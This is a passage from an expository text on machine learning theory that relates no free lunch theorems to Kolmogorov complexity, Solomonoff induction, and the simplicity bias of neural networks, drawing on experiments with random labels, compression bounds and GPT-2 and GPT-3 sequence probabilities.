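Locality, smoothness and hierarchy are particular kinds of structure, and a bank's table of transactions may have none of them. A more general assumption is that the answers to real problems have short descriptions, whatever pattern makes them short. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, relies on a similar assumption. Comparing this assumption with the no free lunch theorems requires an exact measure of simplicity.

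### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. For example, take these two strings of 20 digits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000101110010011

The Python program `print("01"*10)` outputs the first string and is 14 characters long. The second string has no obvious pattern. A program that quotes it in full is 29 characters long, and storing it as a decimal number saves only a few characters. The difference grows with length. Printing a million alternating digits takes only four more characters than printing 20, but printing the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly take a program of about a million bits.

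The simplicity of a learning problem depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the labels from the inputs. If the label is always the last digit of the input, this program is very short, even if the inputs are complicated.

Very few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. To shorten a string of n bits by k bits, we need a program of at most n − k bits that outputs it. There are fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) such programs, and each outputs at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings, the fraction that we can shorten by k bits is less than 2^(1 − k). For k = 20, that is under 2 in a million. Of all the ways to label a million inputs with 0 or 1, fewer than one in 10^3,000 can be output by a program even 1% shorter than the list of labels.

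Almost all the problems in the uniform average are therefore patternless, so a method that does well on every problem with a noticeable pattern barely improves its average.

### Random labels and real ones

Goldblum and colleagues turned this count into a no free lunch theorem of their own. Suppose each of n inputs gets a random label from C classes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

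CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

Here K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and c is a small constant that depends on the language. CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over all inputs, where q is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln C. If the classifier's size is bounded, the term after the minus sign shrinks towards zero as n grows, so on a large enough dataset no such classifier does appreciably better than guessing.

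The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses about log₂(1/q) bits for a label to which the classifier gives probability q, so a label predicted confidently and correctly takes almost no bits. The classifier's program and the coded labels together describe the labels completely. But random labels almost never have a description much shorter than a plain list, so the classifier can't save many more bits than its own program takes up. With two classes, a classifier of a million bits could get at most about 68% of ten million random labels right, and about 52% of a billion.

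Wolpert's theorem concerns only unseen inputs, while this one covers the whole dataset, including any examples used for training. It is compatible with experiments in which large networks memorise random labels, because the weights of such a network must contain about as much information as the labels.

The theorem puts no such limit on data with compressible labels. Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of labels exactly in general, but the length of any program that outputs them is an upper bound on it. Goldblum and colleagues computed such bounds for a range of public tabular datasets. They first discarded examples until all classes were equally common, because otherwise they could have saved bits just by favouring the most common class. They then trained a small network with 250 to 2,000 adjustable numbers, rounded those numbers, and used the network's predictions to encode the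 labels. The total size included the numbers, the encoded labels and about 2.5 KB of program code. They did the same for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using convolutional networks with 2,000 to 5,000 adjustable numbers.

The total was well below the size of a plain list of labels for most of the tables and for both image collections. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, such a list takes about 21 KB. If those labels were random, the chance of shortening the list by at least 1 KB would be less than one in 10^2,400.

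Goldblum and colleagues also compressed raw inputs with an ordinary compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 MB, but to 837 MB when they randomly shuffled the data first. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB, and to 9.69 GB when shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol occurs, so the difference comes from the order of the symbols.

These results rule out the idea that real labels are a uniform sample of all possible labellings, but even a saving of 1% would have been enough to do that. People also tend to collect datasets where they expect to find a pattern. Wolpert and Macready pointed out that a distribution can be far from uniform and still favour the wrong algorithm.

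A guarantee much like the one for empirical risk minimisation connects short descriptions with generalisation. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K(h) is the length of the rule's shortest program in a language in which every program marks its own end. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the margin at 99% confidence is about 0.19 with 100,000 examples and 0.06 with a million. Like the earlier guarantee, this one is only useful if a suitable rule fits the training data well, and for random labels there is almost never a short one.

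### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a complete method of prediction based on program length. It uses the universal prior, a weighting of all computable possibilities that halves for each extra bit of program length. Feeding a computer random coin tosses as its program gives essentially the same weighting, because a particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries, and a particular 11-bit program half as often.

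*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for sequences of binary digits. The weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. Solomonoff induction is prediction by this rule. In effect, the predictor starts with every possible program, drops each one when its output disagrees with the data, and lets the rest vote according to their weights.

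Suppose the first 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1. One program alternates forever and is 100 bits long. Another alternates for 1,000 digits and then outputs only 0s, which takes 120 bits. Both fit the data, but the first has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the second. The uniform average would give them equal weight.

If a program of ℓ bits generates the sequence, this program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), however long x becomes. So M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ). But M(x) is at most the product of all the probabilities that the predictor gave to the digits that actually occurred. If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are those probabilities, then

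log₂(1/q₁) + log₂(1/q₂) + log₂(1/q₃) + … ≤ ℓ

The left side is the predictor's total loss. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so this happens at most ℓ times. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction makes at most 1,000 mistakes on the infinite sequence, while blind guessing makes about 500,000 on the first million digits.

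*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) recounts Solomonoff's 1978 proof that the total expected error is also bounded when the sequence involves chance, if a program can compute the probabilities. We can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will occur.

### Free lunches for learning and search

A sequence predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but a learner in the no free lunch theorems gets no feedback after its training data. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, asked whether the universal prior still helps in this setting. They proved that if there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them are in the training data, some learner has an average off-training-set error below 1/2. The rule that labels everything 1 has a short program, so its weight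 in the prior doesn't vanish as the number of inputs grows. This rule alone gives an advantage to a learner that predicts 1 whenever all its training labels are 1. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how far below 1/2 the error is.

Their main result is about a learner that returns the simplest labelling of all the inputs that agrees with its training data. Suppose there are n inputs, tosses of a weighted coin select a small fraction θ of them for training, and the true labelling has a complexity of K bits. Then the error on the remaining inputs is at most about

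2K / (nθ)

With a million inputs, 100,000 training examples and a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is 2%, or somewhat more with the constants that the formula leaves out. It applies to each labelling separately, not to an average over problems, and is useful whenever the labelling is simple enough compared with the amount of data.

The random selection is essential. Lattimore and Hutter use the example of labelling each of the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 with its first digit. If the training data are the first eight strings, all the labels are 0. The simplest labelling that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. With a random selection, the learner would probably find the true rule, because if a simple but wrong labelling agreed with the true one on every training input, we could use the two labellings to write a shorter description of which inputs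 the coin had selected. A record of coin tosses has no shorter description, so large errors of this kind can't occur.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied search and found a smaller advantage. They proved that algorithms don't tie under the universal prior for any sufficiently large set of candidate solutions, where Streeter's earlier proof had relied on technical conditions. Their proof uses functions like those of the bicycle lock, which are 1 at a single code and 0 at the rest. With a trillion codes, specifying a typical code takes about 40 bits, but a few bits are enough for "the first code". So the function with its 1 at the first code is far more probable than most of its reshufflings, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie. Algorithms also differ in the average number of queries they need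 to find the optimum.

However, this average still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the algorithm. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any algorithm,

average number of queries ≥ c × (|X| + 1)/2

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on |X|. Each lock function has a weight of roughly 1/|X| times a constant, and there are |X| of them, so together they keep a fixed share of the total weight however large |X| becomes. When all codes are equally likely, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 queries on average. If lock functions made up one problem in a million, for instance, the average over a trillion candidates would be at least 500,000 queries, and over two trillion it would be at least a million.

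A few very bad cases can dominate this kind of average. In the example, the bound would still hold if an algorithm found the optimum within ten queries on all the other problems. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the result, because the constants may be tiny and good algorithms may still need far fewer queries than bad ones. They conclude that simplicity alone doesn't make a function easy to optimise. Trying a wrong code on a lock eliminates only that code, whereas a wrong prediction in Solomonoff induction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

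### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a constant. A program written in one language also runs in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so complexities in the second language are greater by at most the length of the interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of the machine that defines the language.

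The long run may be very long, because an interpreter of a million bits allows up to a million extra mistakes. With little data, a suitable language can justify any prediction. Goodman's problem with the six bad bowls arises again here, because a language could have a one-letter command for "bad except when hot, bright and smelly" and need a long program for "always bad". Lattimore and Hutter concede that the choice of language affects short strings fairly strongly, though for natural choices of language they expect the constants in their main theorem to be only around 100 to 500 bits.

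The objection is much weaker for large datasets. Goldblum and colleagues measured their compressed data in Python, which nobody designed with those labels in mind. The choice of language alone could save many kilobytes only if someone had put information about the labels into the language.

### The limits of real computers

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit and no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate the weights more and more closely by running more programs for longer, but it can't in general compute how large the remaining error is.

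The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A short program can run the predictor and always output the digit that the predictor rates less likely. The predictor then gets every digit wrong, although a second predictor with that program built in would get them all right. So a kind of no free lunch theorem still holds when we restrict the world to computable sequences, and only an uncomputable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee.

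Ignoring computing time also means that a problem can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be unlearnable in practice. For example, if a long file of zeros is encrypted with a secure cipher and a 128-bit key, the result can be produced by a short program containing only the cipher, the key and an instruction to encrypt zeros. Solomonoff induction would predict the encrypted file almost perfectly after seeing a small part of it, in effect by trying every key, but no realistic learner could.

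Lattimore and Hutter suggest standard compression programs as a practical substitute. These programs detect only some kinds of pattern, so Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### The charge of circularity

The most basic objection is that the universal prior assumes what it was supposed to show. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that, averaged over all problems, a preference for simplicity brings no gain. Justifying this preference by giving simple problems more weight assumes that the world is simple.

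Everitt and colleagues reply that their assumption is weaker than that. If an unknown computer program generated the objective function, they argue, it is natural to treat all programs evenly by choosing their bits by coin toss, which leads to a preference for simple functions. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the prior is a bias but call it universal, because it favours no particular type of structured problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a longer defence.

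These replies don't fully answer the charge. Treating programs evenly is also a choice of weights, and a sceptic can ask what justifies it, just as Sterkenburg and Grünwald asked Wolpert to justify equal weights on functions. A computable world also need not be simple. A list of a trillion random labels is computable, because a program can contain the whole list. Solomonoff's bound then allows about a trillion mistakes, which makes it useless.

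Evidence about real data, such as the compressed labels, helps only if past problems carry information about future ones. The same is true of the track records of Professors Smith and Jones. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this point against Goldblum and colleagues in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Under equal weights, even a learner that has seen the full answer to every past problem does no better than chance on the next one.

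Evolution does not avoid the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. Each day, the creatures receive one input, and only those that give the correct output survive. After three days, every survivor has given three correct answers. If every function was equally common in the original population, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive the fourth day, the same fraction as if they had guessed at random. Selection produces generalisation only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

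### Predictors that someone could build

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by changing what the universal prior has to achieve. They argue that no rival a person could build would do much better than a universal predictor, and they don't try to prove that the world is simple.

They call all the information available to a learner its information vantage point. For an AI program on a computer, this includes the stored files, the installed software and anything it can download. They measure the length of programs that can draw on all of this information. For example, *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it from the internet, so it is highly accessible to a connected computer. A private file on someone else's machine may be shorter than *Hamlet* but much less accessible.

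Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction with access to this information. For any data x and any rival predictor p,

loss of universal predictor − loss of p ≤ MI(p : x) + constant

where MI(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would shorten the description of the data. A rival whose code contains next year's football results would beat the universal predictor at forecasting them, but nobody can write that code this year, except by luck. A second theorem makes this precise. A design procedure that is r bits long produces, on average, at most about r bits of such information. Whoever designs the rival has to start from the same vantage point, so a short procedure can't be expected to produce a much better predictor.

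This largely answers the objection about language. If the learner has access to a more suitable language, the interpreter for that language is part of the vantage point, and using it requires only a short reference. The argument also avoids the charge of circularity, because the theorem holds for every sequence. If the sequence were coin tosses, neither the universal predictor nor any other predictor that someone could build would do better than guessing.

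The theorem only gives a reason to prefer universal induction to its rivals. It doesn't explain why prediction works at all. Whether prediction works still depends on whether the data have a short description relative to the learner, and the compressed labels are evidence that they often do. Ebtekar and colleagues also suggest that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, though they call the evidence preliminary.

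The theorem applies only to the loss defined above, which rewards a predictor for expressing uncertainty. If we count mistakes instead, Putnam's trick produces a sequence on which the universal predictor is wrong about every digit, whereas at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues don't consider this sequence natural, because no computable process can generate it.

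A more practical limitation is that the comparison allows unlimited computing time, so a new method that makes the same predictions in a thousandth of the time doesn't count as an improvement by the theorem's measure. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Real designers have to search with limited time and hardware.

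## What neural networks prefer to learn

Neural networks are the most successful learners that designers with limited time and hardware have found. Nobody programmed them to look for short descriptions, and a large network can represent so many functions that it seems to rule out almost none. It therefore isn't obvious that networks have a simplicity bias, or any other inductive bias that would explain how they generalise.

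### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks can memorise. They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label picked at random from the ten classes, then trained several standard networks on them with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

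| Network | Test accuracy with true labels | Training accuracy with random labels | Test accuracy with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

After training on random labels, the networks classified new photographs about as well as random guessing among ten classes. This is the situation in Wolpert's theorem, where the training labels carry no information about the labels of new examples. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did far better than chance.

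Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small factor. The networks even fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned over 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough for 50,000 colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each.

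These results are a problem for the usual guarantees in learning theory, which require a model that can't fit everything. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why we can't rescue the guarantees by supposing that training reaches only a simple class of the rules a network can represent. If it did, training and test accuracy would have to be close even for random labels, but they were about 90 points apart.

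Explicit regularisation doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Inception network with two common techniques, randomly cropping the photographs and penalising large weights, its test accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.1%. The techniques helped, but the network achieved most of its accuracy without them.

They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore memorise exceptions and learn the general pattern at the same time. It may learn something about the images even from entirely random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first sometimes helped networks learn from new photographs, but sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

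Larger networks often generalise better, too. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Mikhail Belkin and others made their models steadily larger. Test error first fell and then rose, as statisticians would expect, until the models were just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. As the models grew further, test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

A network's capacity therefore doesn't determine how well it generalises. All four networks in the table fitted the true training labels perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. The difference must come from which function each network learned, out of the many that fit the training data.

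### From weights to functions

Many settings of a network's weights can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might multiply them by the weights u and v, add a constant c, and output 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. If u, v and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Only two of the 16 possible functions are constant, but 16 of the 27 settings produce one of those two. When c is −1, for instance, the output is 0 for every input unless u and v are both 1. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and the remaining three, including parity, have none.

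The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function it produces. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies this map for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can represent almost all of them.

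Valle Pérez and colleagues picked up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice. The r-th most common function had a frequency of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the sample.

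To measure complexity, they used a method from file compression that counts how many new patterns occur as one reads through the string of outputs. All the common functions had low complexity. This fits a general result about maps that themselves have short descriptions, which gives an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the approximate Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The upper bound on P(f) resembles the universal prior, with random weights in place of a random program. It doesn't prove that a network has a simplicity bias, because a map that gave all functions equal probability would also satisfy it. The bound also allows a simple function to be rare. The evidence for the bias comes from counting how often random weights produce each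 function.

Direct counting is impossible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely a four-layer convolutional network with random weights was to produce particular labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used a different measure of complexity, and simpler labellings were again more likely.

A bias in random weights matters only if it survives training. It would certainly survive an extremely slow method that kept picking random weights until the network fitted the training data. This method would find each fitting function with probability proportional to P(f), so it would mostly find simple ones. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent gives roughly the same result as random picking. Mingard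 and others compared the two methods in 2021 and found that they agreed to a first approximation on many datasets and types of network.

### Weakening the bias

The evidence so far is a correlation. Networks have a simplicity bias and they generalise, but some other property could explain why they generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published by Mingard, Rees and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, tested this by varying the strength of the bias.

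They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit applied tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. In such a network, the spread of the initial random weights controls the simplicity bias. With a spread of 1, the bias is about as strong as in the network Valle Pérez and colleagues studied. With a spread of 8, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become much more common.

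For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The network with the weaker bias made significantly more errors on simple targets than the one with the stronger bias, but both did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues note that all three learners would perform equally well on average over all targets, as the no free lunch theorems require.

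Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose that each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). If α is 1, the growth in the number of functions cancels the fall in their individual probability, and all levels of complexity have the same total probability. If α is 0.9, the functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits. With the stronger bias, the measured probabilities were close to the case where α is 1.

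Another experiment shows why flexibility does little harm to a network with the right bias. Mingard and colleagues set an upper limit on complexity and discarded all learned functions above it. Each learner did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. When they raised the limit further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed because it rarely learned the more complex functions now allowed.

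Goldblum and colleagues found something similar when they fitted high-degree polynomials to noisy points, with a larger penalty on terms of higher degree. With few points, these polynomials did at least as well as low-degree ones, and with many points, they did at least as well as high-degree polynomials without the penalty.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would produce. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They combined this probability with how often each level of complexity occurs among networks with random weights. The predictions matched the main trends for both networks and for several sizes of training set.

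They also trained fully connected networks on real images, using 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Again, a larger initial spread made complex functions more common and increased the test error. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digits' labels, the advantage of a stronger bias towards simple functions shrank.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it isn't conclusive. A larger initial spread also changes how signals pass through the layers during training, so the simplicity bias isn't the only thing that differs between the two networks. Mingard and colleagues were also unable to make the bias much stronger than normal. They expect a much stronger bias would do harm, because the network would struggle to learn complex functions.

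### Tables, number sequences and untrained language models

A preference for simple functions should help on many kinds of data, not just the kind a network was designed for. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which suit images because they exploit locality and symmetry. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a picture in which every pixel was one entry. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relationship, yet a small convolutional network still generalised well on them, so its success can't come from spatial structure. Even so, methods based on decision trees have often beaten neural networks on tables.

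They also tested GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. The test used number sequences generated by short formulas that contain only the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, much as in the universal prior. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smaller ones did.

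GPT-3's vast training text must have included many simple number sequences, so this bias could have come from there. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2, an older model from 2019, with its weights set at random. They had it generate a million sequences of ten symbols, each a 0 or a 1. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. The simplest sequences were again far more common than complex ones.

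But the effect of the untrained network almost disappears for longer sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each of several sources and calculated the average complexity.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest version tested | 46.34 |

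Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that the difference between the first two rows is statistically significant. It is, given so many sequences, but it is only about a hundredth of the difference between coin tosses and the trained model of the same size. By this measure, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for simple sequences came from training on text. The measure is crude because it counts only exact repetition. The result may also be partly due to the model picking each symbol at random from its calculated probabilities, which breaks up patterns.

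Within both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, larger trained models had a stronger simplicity bias. Much larger models have since replaced both families and may have an even stronger bias, but this is an extrapolation.

### A guarantee from compression

A simplicity bias explains generalisation only if simple functions tend to be right about new inputs. The most direct theoretical support for this is the bound from the previous section, which limits the gap between a rule's training error and its true error to

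√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for a rule of K bits and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If we can compress a trained network to 10,000 bits, then with 99% confidence, the gap between its error on the training examples and its expected error on new ones is at most about 26 percentage points with 50,000 training examples, and about 6 with a million. This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights that compresses to the same length.

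Goldblum and colleagues compressed networks this far with the method they used for labels, in which a fixed random formula computes all the weights from a small set of adjustable numbers. For the tables they had turned into pictures, the resulting bounds were close to the networks' actual test errors. They conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

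The bound also explains the experiments with random labels. A program that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits. With K this large, the bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing. The same network can have a useful guarantee after training on true labels and none after training on random ones, because the bound depends on the function the network learned, not on all the functions it could represent.

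Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that any theorem links the simplicity of an individual rule to generalisation. The proof of the compression bound partly supports them, although the bound itself looks like a counterexample. For a single rule chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover all rules at once, we divide the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving each rule δ × 2^(−K). These shares add up to at most δ because there are so few short programs. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound.

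This proof doesn't require the rules with large shares to be simple in any ordinary sense. We could give the largest shares to a thousand very complicated rules, and those rules would have the best guarantees, provided that we picked them before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that calling a rule simple doesn't explain why it generalises. The explanation must also include the fact that rules with short programs in an ordinary programming language fit real data well. Goldblum and colleagues have evidence of this for the datasets they compressed, but no proof that it holds in general.

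The guarantee also has practical limits. It assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and it covers the compressed network, which may behave differently from one trained in the usual way. It also can't give a small gap for a network that perfectly fits noisy labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible rule is wrong on 10% of new examples, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least ten percentage points, however much data it was trained on. Networks like this often work well in practice, so the bound can't fully explain why they do.

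### When the bias is wrong or missing

Not all neural networks have the simplicity bias. The experiments with tanh show that it depends on the units and the initial weights. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined other components of untrained networks and found that the bias also depends on choices such as replacing negative sums with zero, rescaling the signals between layers, and adding each layer's input to its output. Other designs can favour functions of almost any complexity.

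In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues then searched automatically for the operation that each unit should apply on a given task. For images, the best operations were nearly identical to the standard ones. For some other tasks, including learning from tables and predicting numerical values, operations that favoured more complex functions did better. The usual bias towards simple functions therefore suits images but not every task.

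Networks also fail to learn some functions that have short descriptions. The standard example is parity. Suppose each input has 30 binary digits, and the label records whether a hidden group of those digits contains an even number of 1s. A program for this rule needs 30 bits to specify the group, plus a few instructions. There are about a billion possible groups, and any two of them give the same label for exactly half of all inputs. After 40 random examples, the chance that any wrong group still fits them all is less than one in 1,000. A computer can find the right group almost instantly by solving a set of linear equations.

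Gradient descent fails on this problem because the slopes it follows contain almost no information about the hidden group. These slopes depend on the labels only through the labels' correlations with functions that the network computes. The possible parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, so any one function can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. Its typical correlation with a randomly chosen rule is about 1 in 33,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation without roughly a billion examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made this argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). In their experiments, networks learned parity for short inputs but did no better than guessing at around 30 digits.

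How hard parity is to learn depends on what the training data include. If they include the parity after each successive digit of the group, every step involves only two digits, and a network can learn it easily. But with only the inputs and final labels, parity is like the encrypted file of zeros, because a short program exists but gradient descent can't find it.

A simplicity bias can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs is standing on grass and every camel on sand. The rule "green background means cow" is simpler than any description of a cow and makes no mistakes on these photographs or on new ones from the same source, but it fails on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a very simple solution is probably a shortcut of this kind. The proposed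 remedy starts by training a small network that can learn only simple rules. If that network does well on a hard problem, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

### The network or the training procedure

Researchers disagree about whether the useful bias comes mainly from the network's design or from gradient descent. The case for gradient descent is clearest in linear models, which only multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the single training example requires u + v = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit, such as 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. If both weights start at zero, the error has the same slope with respect to each, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts and ends with u = v = 1. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares, even though the training error includes no penalty for large weights.

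Zhang and colleagues describe this effect for linear models in general and suggest that gradient descent may regularise deep networks in a similar way. They add that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others. In their results, AlexNet was 24 percentage points more accurate than the network with three fully connected layers, though they trained both with stochastic gradient descent.

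Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the training procedure is secondary, because networks also generalise when trained in other ways. In the studies they cite, replacing stochastic gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, changed test accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues agree and cite later work in which networks trained without gradients also generalised. They argue that the network's design gives good solutions a much larger share of the possible weight settings, so almost any search that fits the training data will tend to find one.

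Mingard and colleagues take a position in between. They think the bias already present in random weights explains much of why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They expect training to matter more in explaining why some networks generalise better than others, particularly because it lets a network learn useful features of the data. Their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, attributed much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases "well beyond just simplicity". The published version more specifically credits biases that the training procedure introduces.

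Parity and GPT-2 suggest that a network's initial bias only partly determines what it learns. A network can represent parity on 30 digits, but gradient descent doesn't find it. GPT-2 had almost no preference for simple long sequences until it had learned from text, so the network's design and gradient descent weren't enough without the data. The no free lunch theorems apply to the whole learner, wherever its bias comes from, but anyone trying to improve a learner has to know whether to change the network, the training procedure or the data.

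## Systems that improve their own methods

Researchers usually make such changes themselves, but a program can also try them out. Meta-learning uses performance on some tasks to choose or improve the method for later ones. In recursive self-improvement, the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. The no free lunch theorem for search covers such a system too, although the no free lunch theorems appear to compare only fixed algorithms.

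### A program that rewrites itself

Theorem 1 of Wolpert and Macready covers any rule that picks the next query from the earlier queries and their values. A program that rewrites its own code after every query still follows one fixed rule of this kind, because its original code and its observations determine each rewrite, and so each new query. By the theorem, its average performance over all functions is no better than that of random search.

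The example of four points in a line shows how the gains and losses cancel. Suppose a program starts with the climber's rule, which is to query points 2 and 3 and then the end point next to the higher one. If the two middle values differ by exactly 2, the program treats the function as too rough for climbing and switches to the descender's rule. The switch lets it find the 3 in 3021 and 1203, where the climber fails, but makes it miss the 3 in 3201 and 1023, where the climber succeeds. It still succeeds on 18 of the 24 arrangements, like every other algorithm.

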